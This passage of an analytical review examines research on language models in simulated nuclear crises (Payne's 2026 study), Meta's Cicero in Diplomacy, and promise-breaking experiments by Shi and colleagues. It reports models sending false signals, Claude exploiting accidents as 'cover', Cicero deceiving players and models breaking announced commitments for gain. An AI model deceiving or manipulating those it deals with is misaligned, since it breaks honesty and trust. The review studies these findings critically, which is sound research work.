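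A player can use its public statement to explain that an escalation was accidental. But the opponent can't check this, and a player that escalated on purpose could write the same thing, so the explanation is itself cheap talk.

### Does the opponent read the signal in time?

Payne gives incompatible accounts of when each side sees the other's signal. In Appendix A, he calls signals the only channel for communication within a turn and writes that opponents must decide whether to trust them before seeing what the other side does. In Appendix B, he writes that neither side sees the other's current signal before committing itself, and that signals become visible only in the next turn's memory panel.

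Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* follows the first version, reporting that the models signalled their intentions before acting so their opponents could decide whether to trust them.

The rest of the paper fits Appendix B better. Payne lists what each phase receives as input: the forecast gets the reflection, and the decision gets both. No phase gets the opponent's current signal. In his account, signals and actions become visible together at the end of a turn, for use in future turns. The three-phase description lacks the extra step needed to exchange signals within a turn, in which both models would send their signals, read each other's, and only then choose an action.

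The code is public, in a repository called project_kahn_public. According to the pseudonymous critic skyresearch, in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, it contains one script for the open-ended games, another for those with deadlines, a file of scenario text and prompts, and six configuration files describing the two states. Reading the scripts can show whether either one puts the opponent's current signal into the text a model reads before it chooses its action.

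On turn *t*, a player sends signal *m*ₜ and takes action *a*ₜ, and its opponent takes action *b*ₜ. Territory on that turn depends on *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ. If Appendix B is right, the opponent picks *b*ₜ knowing only the signals and actions up to turn *t* − 1, so changing *m*ₜ can't change *b*ₜ or who gains territory on turn *t*. From the next turn on, *m*ₜ can influence the opponent, but by then the opponent has also seen *a*ₜ, so it never has a chance to believe a false signal.

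Reputation is the remaining reason for a player to signal honestly, but it is a weaker reason than it seems. Normally, a player keeps its word so that others will believe it next time, but in this version of the game the next immediate signal will also arrive too late for anyone to act on. Payne describes Claude as building trust with reliable signals at low stakes and then exploiting it, which is a natural reading if opponents can see a signal before they respond. If they can't, past signals might still influence an opponent's forecast, but the opponent has no new signal to trust.

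Unlike the immediate signal, conditional signals concern later turns. A threat to retaliate against any further advance reaches the opponent before its next move, even with a one-turn delay. Opponents evidently see these threats, since in one game Claude comments on GPT-5.2's "continued strong conditional statements". So a model can still mislead its opponent about its later actions, and the public statement may offer another way to do so. But these messages are harder to compare with an action than the immediate signal is.

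Timing also affects how to interpret the turn on which an accident turned GPT-5.2's announced nuclear campaign into strategic nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. If it could read the signal in time, it ignored an accurate warning, perhaps because GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out a nuclear threat the turn before. If it couldn't, it had no warning and made a bad forecast from past behaviour. GPT-5.2's earlier bluff could have caused Gemini to disbelieve a true signal only in the first case.

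A model might also try to deceive without knowing that it can't succeed. If the prompt led Claude to think that its opponent would read its signal immediately, a false signal could still be a lie. The models' beliefs about the timing depend on the wording of the prompt, not on what the program did with their signals.

### How spontaneous was the deception?

Payne writes that the models "spontaneously attempt deception" and that this emerged without explicit instruction. This could mean that nobody told the models to mislead their opponents, or that nobody raised the possibility. The published description of the design supports the first reading much better than the second.

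In Appendix B, the entry for the action choice includes the bracketed note "may differ from signal". It isn't clear whether the models saw these words or Payne wrote them only for his readers. Either way, every model had to fill in a signal and an action separately each turn, which suggests that the two can differ. skyresearch objects on these grounds, arguing that the paper treats answers to a structured role-play prompt as emergent behaviour. It also points out that the paper doesn't report varying the framing, which could show how much the prompt matters.

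The models also received regular reminders that others might deceive them. In every reflection phase, they had to assess whether the opponent's signals matched its actions, and the memory panel labelled the mismatches. Payne quotes one model's remark that "their pattern of mismatched signals suggests either deliberate deception or poor impulse control" as an example of unprompted reasoning. The model may have chosen these explanations itself, but it had been asked whether the signals matched the actions.

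The scenario texts in the appendix contain no instruction to deceive and no mention of signals, but they aren't the whole prompt. In the Hacker News thread *Shall we play a game?*, posted by nick238, a commenter relays a complaint about a line in the script for the deadline games that describes nuclear options as potentially important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake. That line isn't about signals, but it is missing from the scenario texts, so the lack of a sentence about deception in those texts is weak evidence that the models never saw one.

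In the *consistency statement*, the model must compare its action with its forecast of the opponent's action. If it acts below the predicted level, it must explain why this makes sense given the territory, the military balance and the risk of miscalculation. If it acts at or above that level, it must explain why it accepts the risk. It doesn't have to explain a false signal, so it could announce peace, launch a nuclear strike and write a complete consistency statement without mentioning the announcement.

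This affects one of the paper's main pieces of evidence. Payne says that Claude explicitly acknowledged its strategy of exceeding its signals, and quotes its reasoning from turn 40. But Claude begins that passage by writing that it is "escalating significantly above my predicted opponent action". There it is answering the consistency question by comparing its action with what it expected GPT-5.2 to do, and it doesn't mention its own signal.

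Payne recorded 90 fields per turn, including the reasons for both signals and actions, so the data may contain better evidence of deliberate deception. A reason for a signal that already mentions a different planned action would be much stronger evidence than a mismatch between signal and action alone. One could also rerun the crises without the reminders and labels, or with an instruction that signals should be sincere, to find out how far the design suggests deception.

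### Cicero, which wrote its messages from a plan

Payne's models could announce one action and choose another within the same turn. Meta built Cicero, an earlier system for playing the board game Diplomacy, to make that difficult. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) describes the system.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. Each turn they negotiate in private, write down their orders in secret, and then reveal them all at once. A player can rarely get far without support from someone else's armies or fleets, so promises matter a great deal, but the rules don't enforce them.

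Cicero separated deciding from talking. A planning component predicted what each player would do, based on the board and the conversation so far, and used those predictions to pick good moves for Cicero. It then passed a language model an *intent*, which contained the moves it had planned for Cicero and for the player Cicero was talking to. The language model wrote a message to match the intent. Filters removed messages that made no sense, didn't match the intent or would have hurt Cicero's position. The planner ran again as the conversation went on, and Cicero's final orders came from the latest plan.

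In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Its developers described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2024). In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend them if anybody invaded there. Once England trusted it, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the agreement with Germany before the promise to England. In another example, when a player asked where Cicero had been during ten minutes offline, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

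Mike Lewis, one of the developers, had said that Cicero never intentionally backstabs anyone, because its messages match the moves it is planning at the time, although it sometimes changes its plans. This may be a fair description of how the system was meant to work, but most players would want more from an ally. Someone who makes a sincere promise and drops it as soon as a better move turns up hasn't lied, but isn't reliable. Basing messages on a plan doesn't make the planner stick to what Cicero has already said. It also has little effect on statements that aren't about moves, such as the one about the girlfriend.

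A change of plan is a weaker defence in the North Sea case, since Cicero seems to have been pursuing the attack before, during and after its promise. Cicero's design has an advantage over an ordinary language model here, because its plan is a list of moves separate from the message, so researchers can check the intent behind each message. If Cicero's intent already included the attack when it wrote to England, the promise was insincere. If the intent at that moment was to defend England, Lewis's account still holds, although England was no better off.

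*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) concludes from about two dozen games between Cicero and human players that Cicero won through strategy and had difficulty with both deception and persuasion. This suggests that deception wasn't the main reason Cicero won. It doesn't refute the examples from Park and colleagues, since Cicero could be bad at deception and still sometimes deceive.

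### The choices a designer makes

*Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark* (lechmazur) describes a much simpler game. Several models talk in public, and then each secretly picks a move of 1, 3 or 5 steps. Players who pick the same number don't advance.

| Design | When others read the message | What the message contains | Do others learn the action? | Does play repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | On the next turn, if Appendix B is right | One option from the ladder, a conditional threat and a public statement | Yes, but accidents look deliberate | Yes, for up to 40 turns |
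| Shi and colleagues | Before the final choices | An action assigned by the experimenters | Not in time to respond | No |
| Taylor and Bergen | After the sender has chosen, before the receiver does | Free text | Not before the receiver chooses | No |
| Step Race | Before the moves | Free conversation | At least from who advances | Yes, until the race ends |
| Cicero | Before the orders | Free text based on planned moves | Yes, every turn | Yes, with the same players |

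The timing of the message matters most. In Payne's game, the immediate signal may arrive too late to affect the receiver's choice. In Taylor and Bergen's experiments, the model writes its message too late to affect its own choice. In the other three designs, a message can still influence both the sender's and the receiver's choices.

What we can learn from a mismatch between signal and action depends on who writes the message. Assigned announcements, like those of Shi and colleagues, can't be used to test sincerity. When a model has to choose its signal from a menu, mismatches are easy to measure, but the model can't give a vague signal such as "some kind of nuclear response". In Payne's game, it can't leave the immediate signal blank either. A leader who wants to keep a plan secret would normally say nothing. Here, the leader has to reveal the plan or announce something false, so some mismatches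 may occur because the leader can't stay silent. Free text allows silence, hints and half-truths. It probably leads to fewer outright false statements, but someone then has to decide what the model promised in each message.

It also matters whether one call to the model produces both the message and the action. Payne writes that the consistency statement comes from the same call as the decision, and he lists no separate call for the signal, so all three probably come from one call. In that case, the model gets no new information between signal and action. It could still reconsider, because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end and may write the signal before it has worked out what to do. With two calls, the second can include other players' messages, which allows honest changes of plan. The second call also needs to include the model's own message, because the model may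 otherwise contradict it, having no record of it.

A deceiver needs to fear the receiver's response only if the receiver learns of the action. Noise, such as Payne's accidents, weakens that deterrent and damages some honest players' reputations.

In repeated play, a good reputation is valuable only while enough turns remain to use it. In Payne's deadline games, the models know that the game will end after 12, 15 or 20 turns at the latest, and on the last turn they have no future opponent to convince. A game can also end earlier if one side gets far enough ahead, so a model that expects to win this turn has little reason to protect its reputation for the next.

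The payoffs can reward honesty even in a single round. In the Step Race, a player that plans to move 5 steps benefits from telling the others, so that they avoid 5. If it plans to move 3, claiming 5 could push the others towards 3 and cause a collision. But when one player is about to win, a trailing player has a reason to promise to pick a different number from the leader and then pick the same one, since that stops them both.

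## What did models do in the simulated nuclear crises?

Payne ran 21 games totaling 329 turns. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time.

| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
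| Action above signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action below signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Average gap, in points | +27 | −8 | +14 |
| Opponents rated its signals "highly credible" | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Opponents rated its signals "not credible" | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Wins in open-ended games | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins in games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The wins exclude games that models played against themselves. An action matched the signal if it was within 50 points of it, which is a lenient test among the conventional options.

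When the models' actions differed from their signals, Claude usually did more than it had announced, while GPT-5.2 more often did less. Gemini did more about as often as it did less, so an opponent couldn't correct for its signals by consistently adjusting them up or down.

### How Claude departed from its signals

How often Claude's actions matched its signals depended on how far it was escalating. When its action was below 200 on the scale, it matched its signal 84% of the time and exceeded it only 3% of the time. It exceeded its signal 70% of the time between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. Payne's view that Claude built trust in order to exploit it rests on these figures.

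The figures for the higher levels are based on few actions. Combined with Claude's overall rates, they imply that about three quarters of its roughly 190 actions were below 200, which leaves only about 45 above. Payne also groups turns by action rather than by signal, which by itself produces some of the pattern. A player that picks 850 could have signalled only two higher options, so if its signal and action differ, the action will probably be the higher of the two.

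Payne's own summary of the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives better evidence of intent. It quotes Claude's private reasoning from a turn on which Claude signalled conventional action and then launched a nuclear attack. Claude thought its opponent expected more restraint, and wrote that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". So Claude meant to surprise its opponent. But Claude attributed the opponent's expectation to its own previous responses, and the passage doesn't show that it sent the false signal to create that expectation.

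Claude also made use of accidents, reasoning in one case that the accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". After an accident, the software prompted the player to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did. Opponents tended to attribute accidents to the other side's character.

### Good descriptions and bad forecasts

The credibility ratings followed the match rates fairly well, with Claude and GPT-5.2 far ahead of Gemini. But opponents rated Claude and GPT-5.2 almost the same, although one tended to do more than it announced and the other less. A single credibility rating doesn't show that difference, which matters a great deal to someone deciding how to defend themselves.

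Some opponents did notice that Claude habitually went further than it had signaled. GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them". Elsewhere it attributed the habit to poor self-calibration, as if Claude couldn't control its own escalation. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and didn't consider that a rival might be inconsistent on purpose.

Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next action were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Opponents' actions averaged 43 points above GPT-5.2's forecasts and 55 points below Gemini's, while Claude's forecasts had almost no bias.

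These averages are a poor measure of how accurate the forecasts were on the turns that decided games. A model that forecasts a full-scale conventional assault (80) every turn would look accurate while the opponent fights conventionally, then miss by 645 points when the opponent launches a nuclear campaign (725). GPT-5.2's forecasts were at least 200 points too low 11% of the time, compared with 8% for Gemini and 6% for Claude.

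The worst forecasting errors often came just after the model had described the danger correctly. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was about one point of territory short of winning outright. It noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities (850) and won. In another game, Gemini suspected that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but forecast a lesser nuclear threat (350). GPT-5.2 chose its final warning (950), and an accident turned this into strategic nuclear war.

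Payne concludes that the models recognized the danger but couldn't account for it in their forecasts. The forecast format could explain part of this more simply, because a model had to name a single action. If Gemini put the chance of restraint at 70% and the chance of a strike at 30%, its best single forecast was restraint, which is also what a model that had missed the danger would forecast. The models also stated their confidence, but only as high, medium or low. A forecast with a probability for each option would show whether Gemini ignored its own warning.

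Some of the descriptions are also less impressive than they seem. GPT-5.2 described Gemini as erratic, given to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk, and Payne presents this as an example of a perceptive assessment that emerged during play. But the intelligence briefing for State Alpha describes Premier Beta in almost the same words, including "dangerously high" risk tolerance, and GPT-5.2 wrote its description on turn 3 and cited the leader's profile as its source.

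### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

Nine games were open-ended, and the other twelve had a deadline, at which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its average action rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's and Gemini's barely changed.

Restraint was a disadvantage because the side that took the higher action gained territory. An opponent that expected GPT-5.2 to keep to conventional operations could advance by going a step further, without much fear of what GPT-5.2 would do next. GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal in these games, but this didn't help because opponents didn't expect it to use nuclear weapons. Payne says that opponents found GPT-5.2's restraint credible, and that this encouraged them to attack.

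The ratings support this less clearly than Payne suggests. He cites the 51% of ratings that called GPT-5.2's resolve highly credible, but the models judged resolve separately from the accuracy of its immediate signals. That figure also covers all its games. The share was 43% in open-ended games, slightly below Claude's 46%, and 67% in games with a deadline. Payne's appendix defines resolve as following through on conditional threats, so opponents who thought GPT-5.2 would never act on its threats should have rated it low. Claude, for example, called it a systematic bluffer. It seems more accurate to say that opponents expected little from GPT-5.2, partly because it announced restraint and kept to it, and partly because it made threats it didn't carry out.

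It is also unclear whether GPT-5.2's restraint drew more aggression than the model would otherwise have faced. In the scenario about leading an alliance, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to 850, while the one between Claude and GPT-5.2 peaked at 575. Claude needed less escalation to beat GPT-5.2, so restraint made GPT-5.2 easier to beat, but one game of each kind isn't enough to show that it provoked more aggression.

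GPT-5.2's reasoning changed when the game had a deadline. It was behind on the last turn of a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". Its signals and actions had matched perfectly over the previous five turns, and Claude predicted another conventional assault, but GPT-5.2 used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, though he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. His main example is the game in which it bluffed on turn 18 and launched a nuclear campaign on turn 19. The reasoning he quotes from turn 19 is about the approaching end of the game and GPT-5.2's loss of territory rather than what Gemini had come to believe. GPT-5.2 also announced the nuclear campaign accurately that turn, which would be odd if it planned to surprise Gemini.

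### Was it the deadline?

Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story that came with it. Three of the four deadline scenarios push players towards nuclear weapons. In one, success "requires decisive nuclear action" before the opponent strikes. In another, defeat means the destruction of the regime, so all options must be considered. In the third, State Alpha is weaker in conventional forces and must rely on nuclear deterrence. None of the open-ended scenarios contains similar language. Payne argues that because each model behaved consistently across scenarios, the models were more likely responding to time pressure than to the details of one story.

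The contest over minerals supports his view. Its scenario text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, yet GPT-5.2 reached at least 450 in both of its games there and won both.

Other details count against a simple deadline effect. GPT-5.2 chose its final nuclear warning on turn 5 of a game that could have lasted 15 turns. It had plenty of time left, but the scenario included the statement that whoever hesitated would be annihilated. The open-ended games also had a limit of 40 turns, which the models knew about. One of GPT-5.2's games against Claude went to turn 40, yet GPT-5.2 never went above 450 in any open-ended game, so a known last turn was apparently not enough to change its behaviour.

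The sample is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, it would have lost all four open-ended games about 3% of the time. The reversal comes almost entirely from its games against Claude, where it lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline. Against Gemini, it lost the only open-ended game and won three of five with a deadline.

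In his appendix, Payne briefly mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that allow a better comparison. These rounds had no enforced deadline, and GPT-5.2 de-escalated even though the text presented a first strike as necessary for survival. The story was the same and only the enforcement of the deadline changed, so this is close to the ideal test, but Payne gives no figures for these rounds. They might also explain why he quotes reasoning from turn 18 of a standoff that ends after 12 turns.

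Payne's own explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 to be restrained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers that they rate highly, which may reward peaceful language whatever the situation. Payne suggests that this made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that a deadline could overcome its reluctance. He points out that it never deliberately chose the top rung and described even its nuclear campaign as limited to military targets. He admits that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm his explanation.

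### Threats, retreats and the missing baseline

The models made 285 conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the following turn in 77 cases (27%). GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, Claude 34 and, by subtraction, Gemini 10. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects GPT-5.2's threats, although Claude's rate was similar at 29%.

Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they succeeded, but this measure can't really show that. A threat succeeds if the opponent doesn't do what it was warned against. Suppose GPT-5.2 threatens to retaliate if Claude uses nuclear weapons, and Claude carries on with its conventional attack. Claude may have done what the threat demanded, but Payne would still count the threat as a failure. We would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If that happened 10% of the time, threats worked quite well, but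 if it happened 40% of the time, they backfired.

The same problem affects his result that nuclear escalation rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions on the nuclear part of the ladder. For actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use (450), Payne gives 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix, while his summary for the university gives 25%, perhaps by mixing up the two thresholds. With 28 cases, the difference between 14% and 18% is a single case. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many games ended in an outright win (86% or 19 of 21) and how many involved a comeback (38% or 35%). These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

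The figure of 95%, which most of the press coverage repeated, is ambiguous because Payne uses it both for games in which the two sides at least signalled nuclear use and for games with tactical nuclear use. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses it for signalling. Payne also counts every action at 450 or above as tactical use, even the two that are only threats. The figure is also a share of games rather than decisions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* notes that even the most aggressive model chose an action at 450 or above at most 11% of the time. Both figures can be right because an average game contained about 31 actions, and one at that level was enough for the game to count.

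Strategic nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one, on turn 4 of the first-strike scenario, and GPT-5.2 reached it by accident in the other two.

### When both sides trust each other

Classical deterrence theory predicts that a crisis will be stable if each side believes the other's threats. Payne thinks the games between copies of the same model challenge this prediction.

| Game | Mutual credibility | First nuclear move | Length |
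|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two Claudes escalated quickly. One was almost beaten by turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened strategic nuclear war while the other made a lesser threat, and it won. Payne calls this a credibility trap, in which each side took the other's threats seriously and answered by escalating.

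But the two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other, and in 40 turns they never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. That announcement is their "nuclear" move on turn 6. The pair with the lowest credibility made a nuclear move first. The three games also used different scenarios, and Gemini's had a deadline. The games show that high credibility doesn't guarantee stability, but they don't show that it speeds up escalation. It seems to matter more what each side believes the other will do, because trusting each other's signals won't calm two sides that are both sure the other will escalate.

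### Rules that reward escalation

No model chose any of the eight de-escalation options. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models did 45 times (6.9% of actions). Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to concede, or that they considered that any concession would ruin their reputation.

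The scoring is a more obvious possible explanation. A player that makes a concession while its opponent does anything stronger loses territory, and territory decides the game. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so both can't gain by stepping back. Nuclear attacks destroy forces, but the player with more territory at the end wins even if it has wrecked both countries. As far as the paper shows, the models never saw an exact scoring formula, but they could see who gained territory after each turn.

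Payne reports that nuclear superiority was useless to a player unwilling to use it, and that the side more willing to escalate gained the upper hand. In the simulation, both findings follow largely from the rule that the side that escalates further takes territory, though they may also be true of real crises.

A later essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes a test of how much the objective matters. In the first two rounds, the models playing the two states set their own agendas, and they found ways out of the crisis even after one state, Red, had acquired new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third round, the experimenters gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the models started using nuclear weapons. Because the test's design differs from Payne's, it doesn't show what his models would have done under different rules, but the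 results make it risky to treat his rates of nuclear use as a fixed property of language models.

The leader profiles may also explain some of the behavior attributed to the models. Payne says that Gemini deliberately cultivated a reputation for irrationality, and quotes it describing its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool. That phrase comes from the profile of Premier Beta, the role Gemini was playing. When Claude played Beta, it also wrote about its "unpredictable reputation" on the first turn, before its actions could have earned it one.

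All three models played both roles, but Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of turns, Claude on 14% and GPT-5.2 never. The profile therefore didn't dictate this behaviour, though it gave the models the idea and the vocabulary for it. Payne also argues that some historical framing is desirable because it lets models use what they know about strategy.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every result, but considers them enough to identify the main patterns. The number of games needed depends on how much a model's choices vary when the situation stays the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose a course of action in written crises, and repeated every question five times with the options in random order. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of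 the escalation questions. GPT-5.2 did so on 47% of them, and on 21% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such differences have many chances to change the outcome of a 20-turn crisis, so a second run of the same game might well have had a different winner.

### Panda and Reddie's critique

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, praise Payne's three-phase design and say that his claims are more careful than the headlines. They object to calling this kind of exercise wargaming. Analysts run wargames to study how people judge and decide under pressure, and much of what they learn comes from watching players argue and questioning them afterwards. Games between language models produce data about language models, and Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to treat those games as evidence about human crises.

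Payne had answered part of Panda and Reddie's criticism before they wrote it. He told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists and will do so more often. There is little disagreement here, since Panda and Reddie accept that such games can teach us about the models. But Payne also hopes to use simulations to explore how deterrence works and to refine theories about states, which he says requires calibrating the models against human reasoning. His own comparisons with human leaders are analogies, because nobody had people play the same 21 games, so for now Panda and Reddie have the stronger argument on this point.

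Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the escalation. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about de-escalating or accepting defeat. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a distorted picture. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the three models presumably learned from much of the same strategic literature, yet GPT-5.2 was restrained for 40 turns at a time. Panda and Reddie also write that Payne links RLHF to escalation, but he suggests that it made GPT-5.2 more restrained.

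### Earlier and later experiments

Before Payne's study, Rivera and co-authors (2024) put earlier models in charge of invented nations that could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first, but peaceful actions remained more common, and violent or nuclear escalation was rare, though it appeared in most models. The same article says that Xu and co-authors (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 later models, along with deception that nobody had asked for. Nuclear weapons were rare in the 2024 study but appeared in nearly every one of Payne's games. Newer models may be more aggressive, but the studies' rules differ too much for us to tell.

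Two experiments from August 2026 tested GPT-5.2 again, alongside newer versions of Claude and Gemini, with very different results. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision on the last turn of a game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the prompt said its leadership expected it to win, and a launch would win immediately with no possible retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario and the language of the prompt. With English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when it was losing and never when it was level or ahead.

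This makes it harder to believe Payne's suggestion that GPT-5.2 has a lasting reluctance to take the final step. The model launched even when it was already certain to win, so fear of defeat can't explain the launch. But Touchent's prompt deliberately left out civilians and suffering and presented the decision as a move in an academic game, whereas the top rung of Payne's ladder mentions attacks on population centres.

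In the written crises of Jensen and colleagues, by contrast, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, GPT-5.2's combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use rose by 4.2 percentage points. This effect was real but modest compared with the change Payne saw between his open-ended and deadline games, where existential stakes, time pressure and a losing position could all occur together.

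In both experiments, models make a decision without making a separate announcement. The experiments can measure how readily a newer model chooses to use nuclear weapons, but not whether it would have warned its opponent first, or whether the warning would have been true.

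## Do models keep promises when the payoffs are known?

Without an exact scoring formula, it is hard to say what a false signal was worth to Payne's models. In a game with stated payoffs, we can calculate what a player gains by breaking a promise and check whether models break promises for that gain. In games played only once, most models chose almost as if they had announced nothing. In some repeated games, they kept their promises much more often, at least where doing so also raised their payoff.

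### What a broken promise is worth

Shi and colleagues calculate the deception incentive as if all the other players will keep their word:

deception incentive = payoff from the player's best action − payoff from its announced action

In the Public Goods game, each player starts with 5 tokens and contributes any number of them to a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally, and players keep whatever they didn't contribute. With *n* players and total contributions *T*, a player who contributes *a* gets 5 − *a* + 1.5*T*/*n*.

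Suppose four players all announce that they will contribute 5 tokens. If they all do, the 20 tokens become 30 and each player gets 7.5. If one contributes nothing instead, the 15 tokens become 22.5 and each player's share is 5.625. The player who broke the promise also keeps its 5 tokens, for a total of 10.625. Its deception incentive is the difference between 10.625 and 7.5, which is 3.125.

| All four announced 5 tokens | Promise-breaker gets | Each other player gets | Group total |
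|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the promise | – | 7.5 | 30 |
| One player contributes nothing | 10.625 | 5.625 | 27.5 |
| Nobody contributes anything | 5 | – | 20 |

A contributed token returns only 0.375 to the player who gave it, so holding it back gains 0.625 whatever the others do. The incentive to break a promise is therefore 0.625 for each token promised, and it is zero only when a player promises to contribute nothing. If all four players hold back all their tokens, each gets 5, which is less than they would have had by keeping their promises.

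Shi and colleagues sort broken promises into four kinds, according to what happens to the player and to the group if everyone else does as announced. One of their examples uses the Diner's Dilemma, a game in which friends split a restaurant bill equally. The cheap dish is worth $5 to the person who eats it and costs $2, while the expensive one is worth $10 and costs $8.

| Kind | Own payoff | Group's outcome | Example |
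|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Doesn't get worse | Announce 1 fish, then take 5 from a lake that can spare them |
| Selfish | Rises | Gets worse | Announce 5 tokens, then contribute none |
| Altruistic | Doesn't rise | Improves | Announce the expensive dish, then order the cheap one |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't rise | Doesn't improve | Announce a trip to an empty bar, then stay at home |

The label "win-win" is too generous for the first kind, because the benefit can depend on only one player breaking a promise. Suppose three fishermen each announce that they will take 1 fish, and the lake collapses if the total catch exceeds 9. One of them can take 5 without harming anybody, because the total is then 7. If two of them take 5, the total is 11 and everyone gets nothing. The experiment can't show this because it tests a single model against fixed announcements.

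### Nine models, one choice at a time

Each model received the rules, its own announcement and a summary of the other players' announcements, and then chose in private. Shi and colleagues asked each model five times per scenario and used the most common answer. They used six games with three, four and five players. The sixth game, Weakest Link, pays each player $3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $2 times the player's own effort.

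The overall rate of 56.6% broken promises hardly depended on the size of the group, but it varied a lot between models.

| Model | Promises broken, all games | Promises broken, Public Goods | Broken promises explained without mentioning the announcement | Broken promises explained with explicit or strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 82% | 39% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% | 83% | 3% |
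| GPT-5 | 64% | 83% | 45% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 37% | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 46% | 26% | 34% |
| Qwen3 235B | 57% | 83% | 19% | 40% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 50% | 81% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 29% | 47% | 17% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29% | 0% | 59% | 5% |

A useful baseline for these rates is how often a player would contradict its own announcement if it ignored it. The scenario counts in the paper's appendix imply that each possible announcement appeared equally often with each summary of the others' announcements. A player that ignores its announcement would therefore contradict it half the time in a game with two options and five times out of six in a game with six. There were three games of each kind, so the average is 66.7%.

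GPT-5-mini scored exactly that for every group size. The average model kept its word only slightly more often than a player that ignored its own announcements would, and only Qwen3 30B gave its announcements a lot of weight. This supports the paper's claim that public promises barely bind these models. But a model that contributes nothing to Public Goods, whatever it announced, breaks 83% of its promises there without deciding to deceive anyone.

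Some of the mismatches look like confusion. In every scenario of the three-player El Farol game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced, and half the time this left it worse off.

Shi and colleagues also calculate an exploitation rate for each kind of deviation, which is how often models chose it when it was available. The rates were 72.9% for win-win deviations, 38.4% for selfish ones, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones. The researchers take the gap between the first two rates as a sign that most models would rather benefit themselves without harming others than exploit them.

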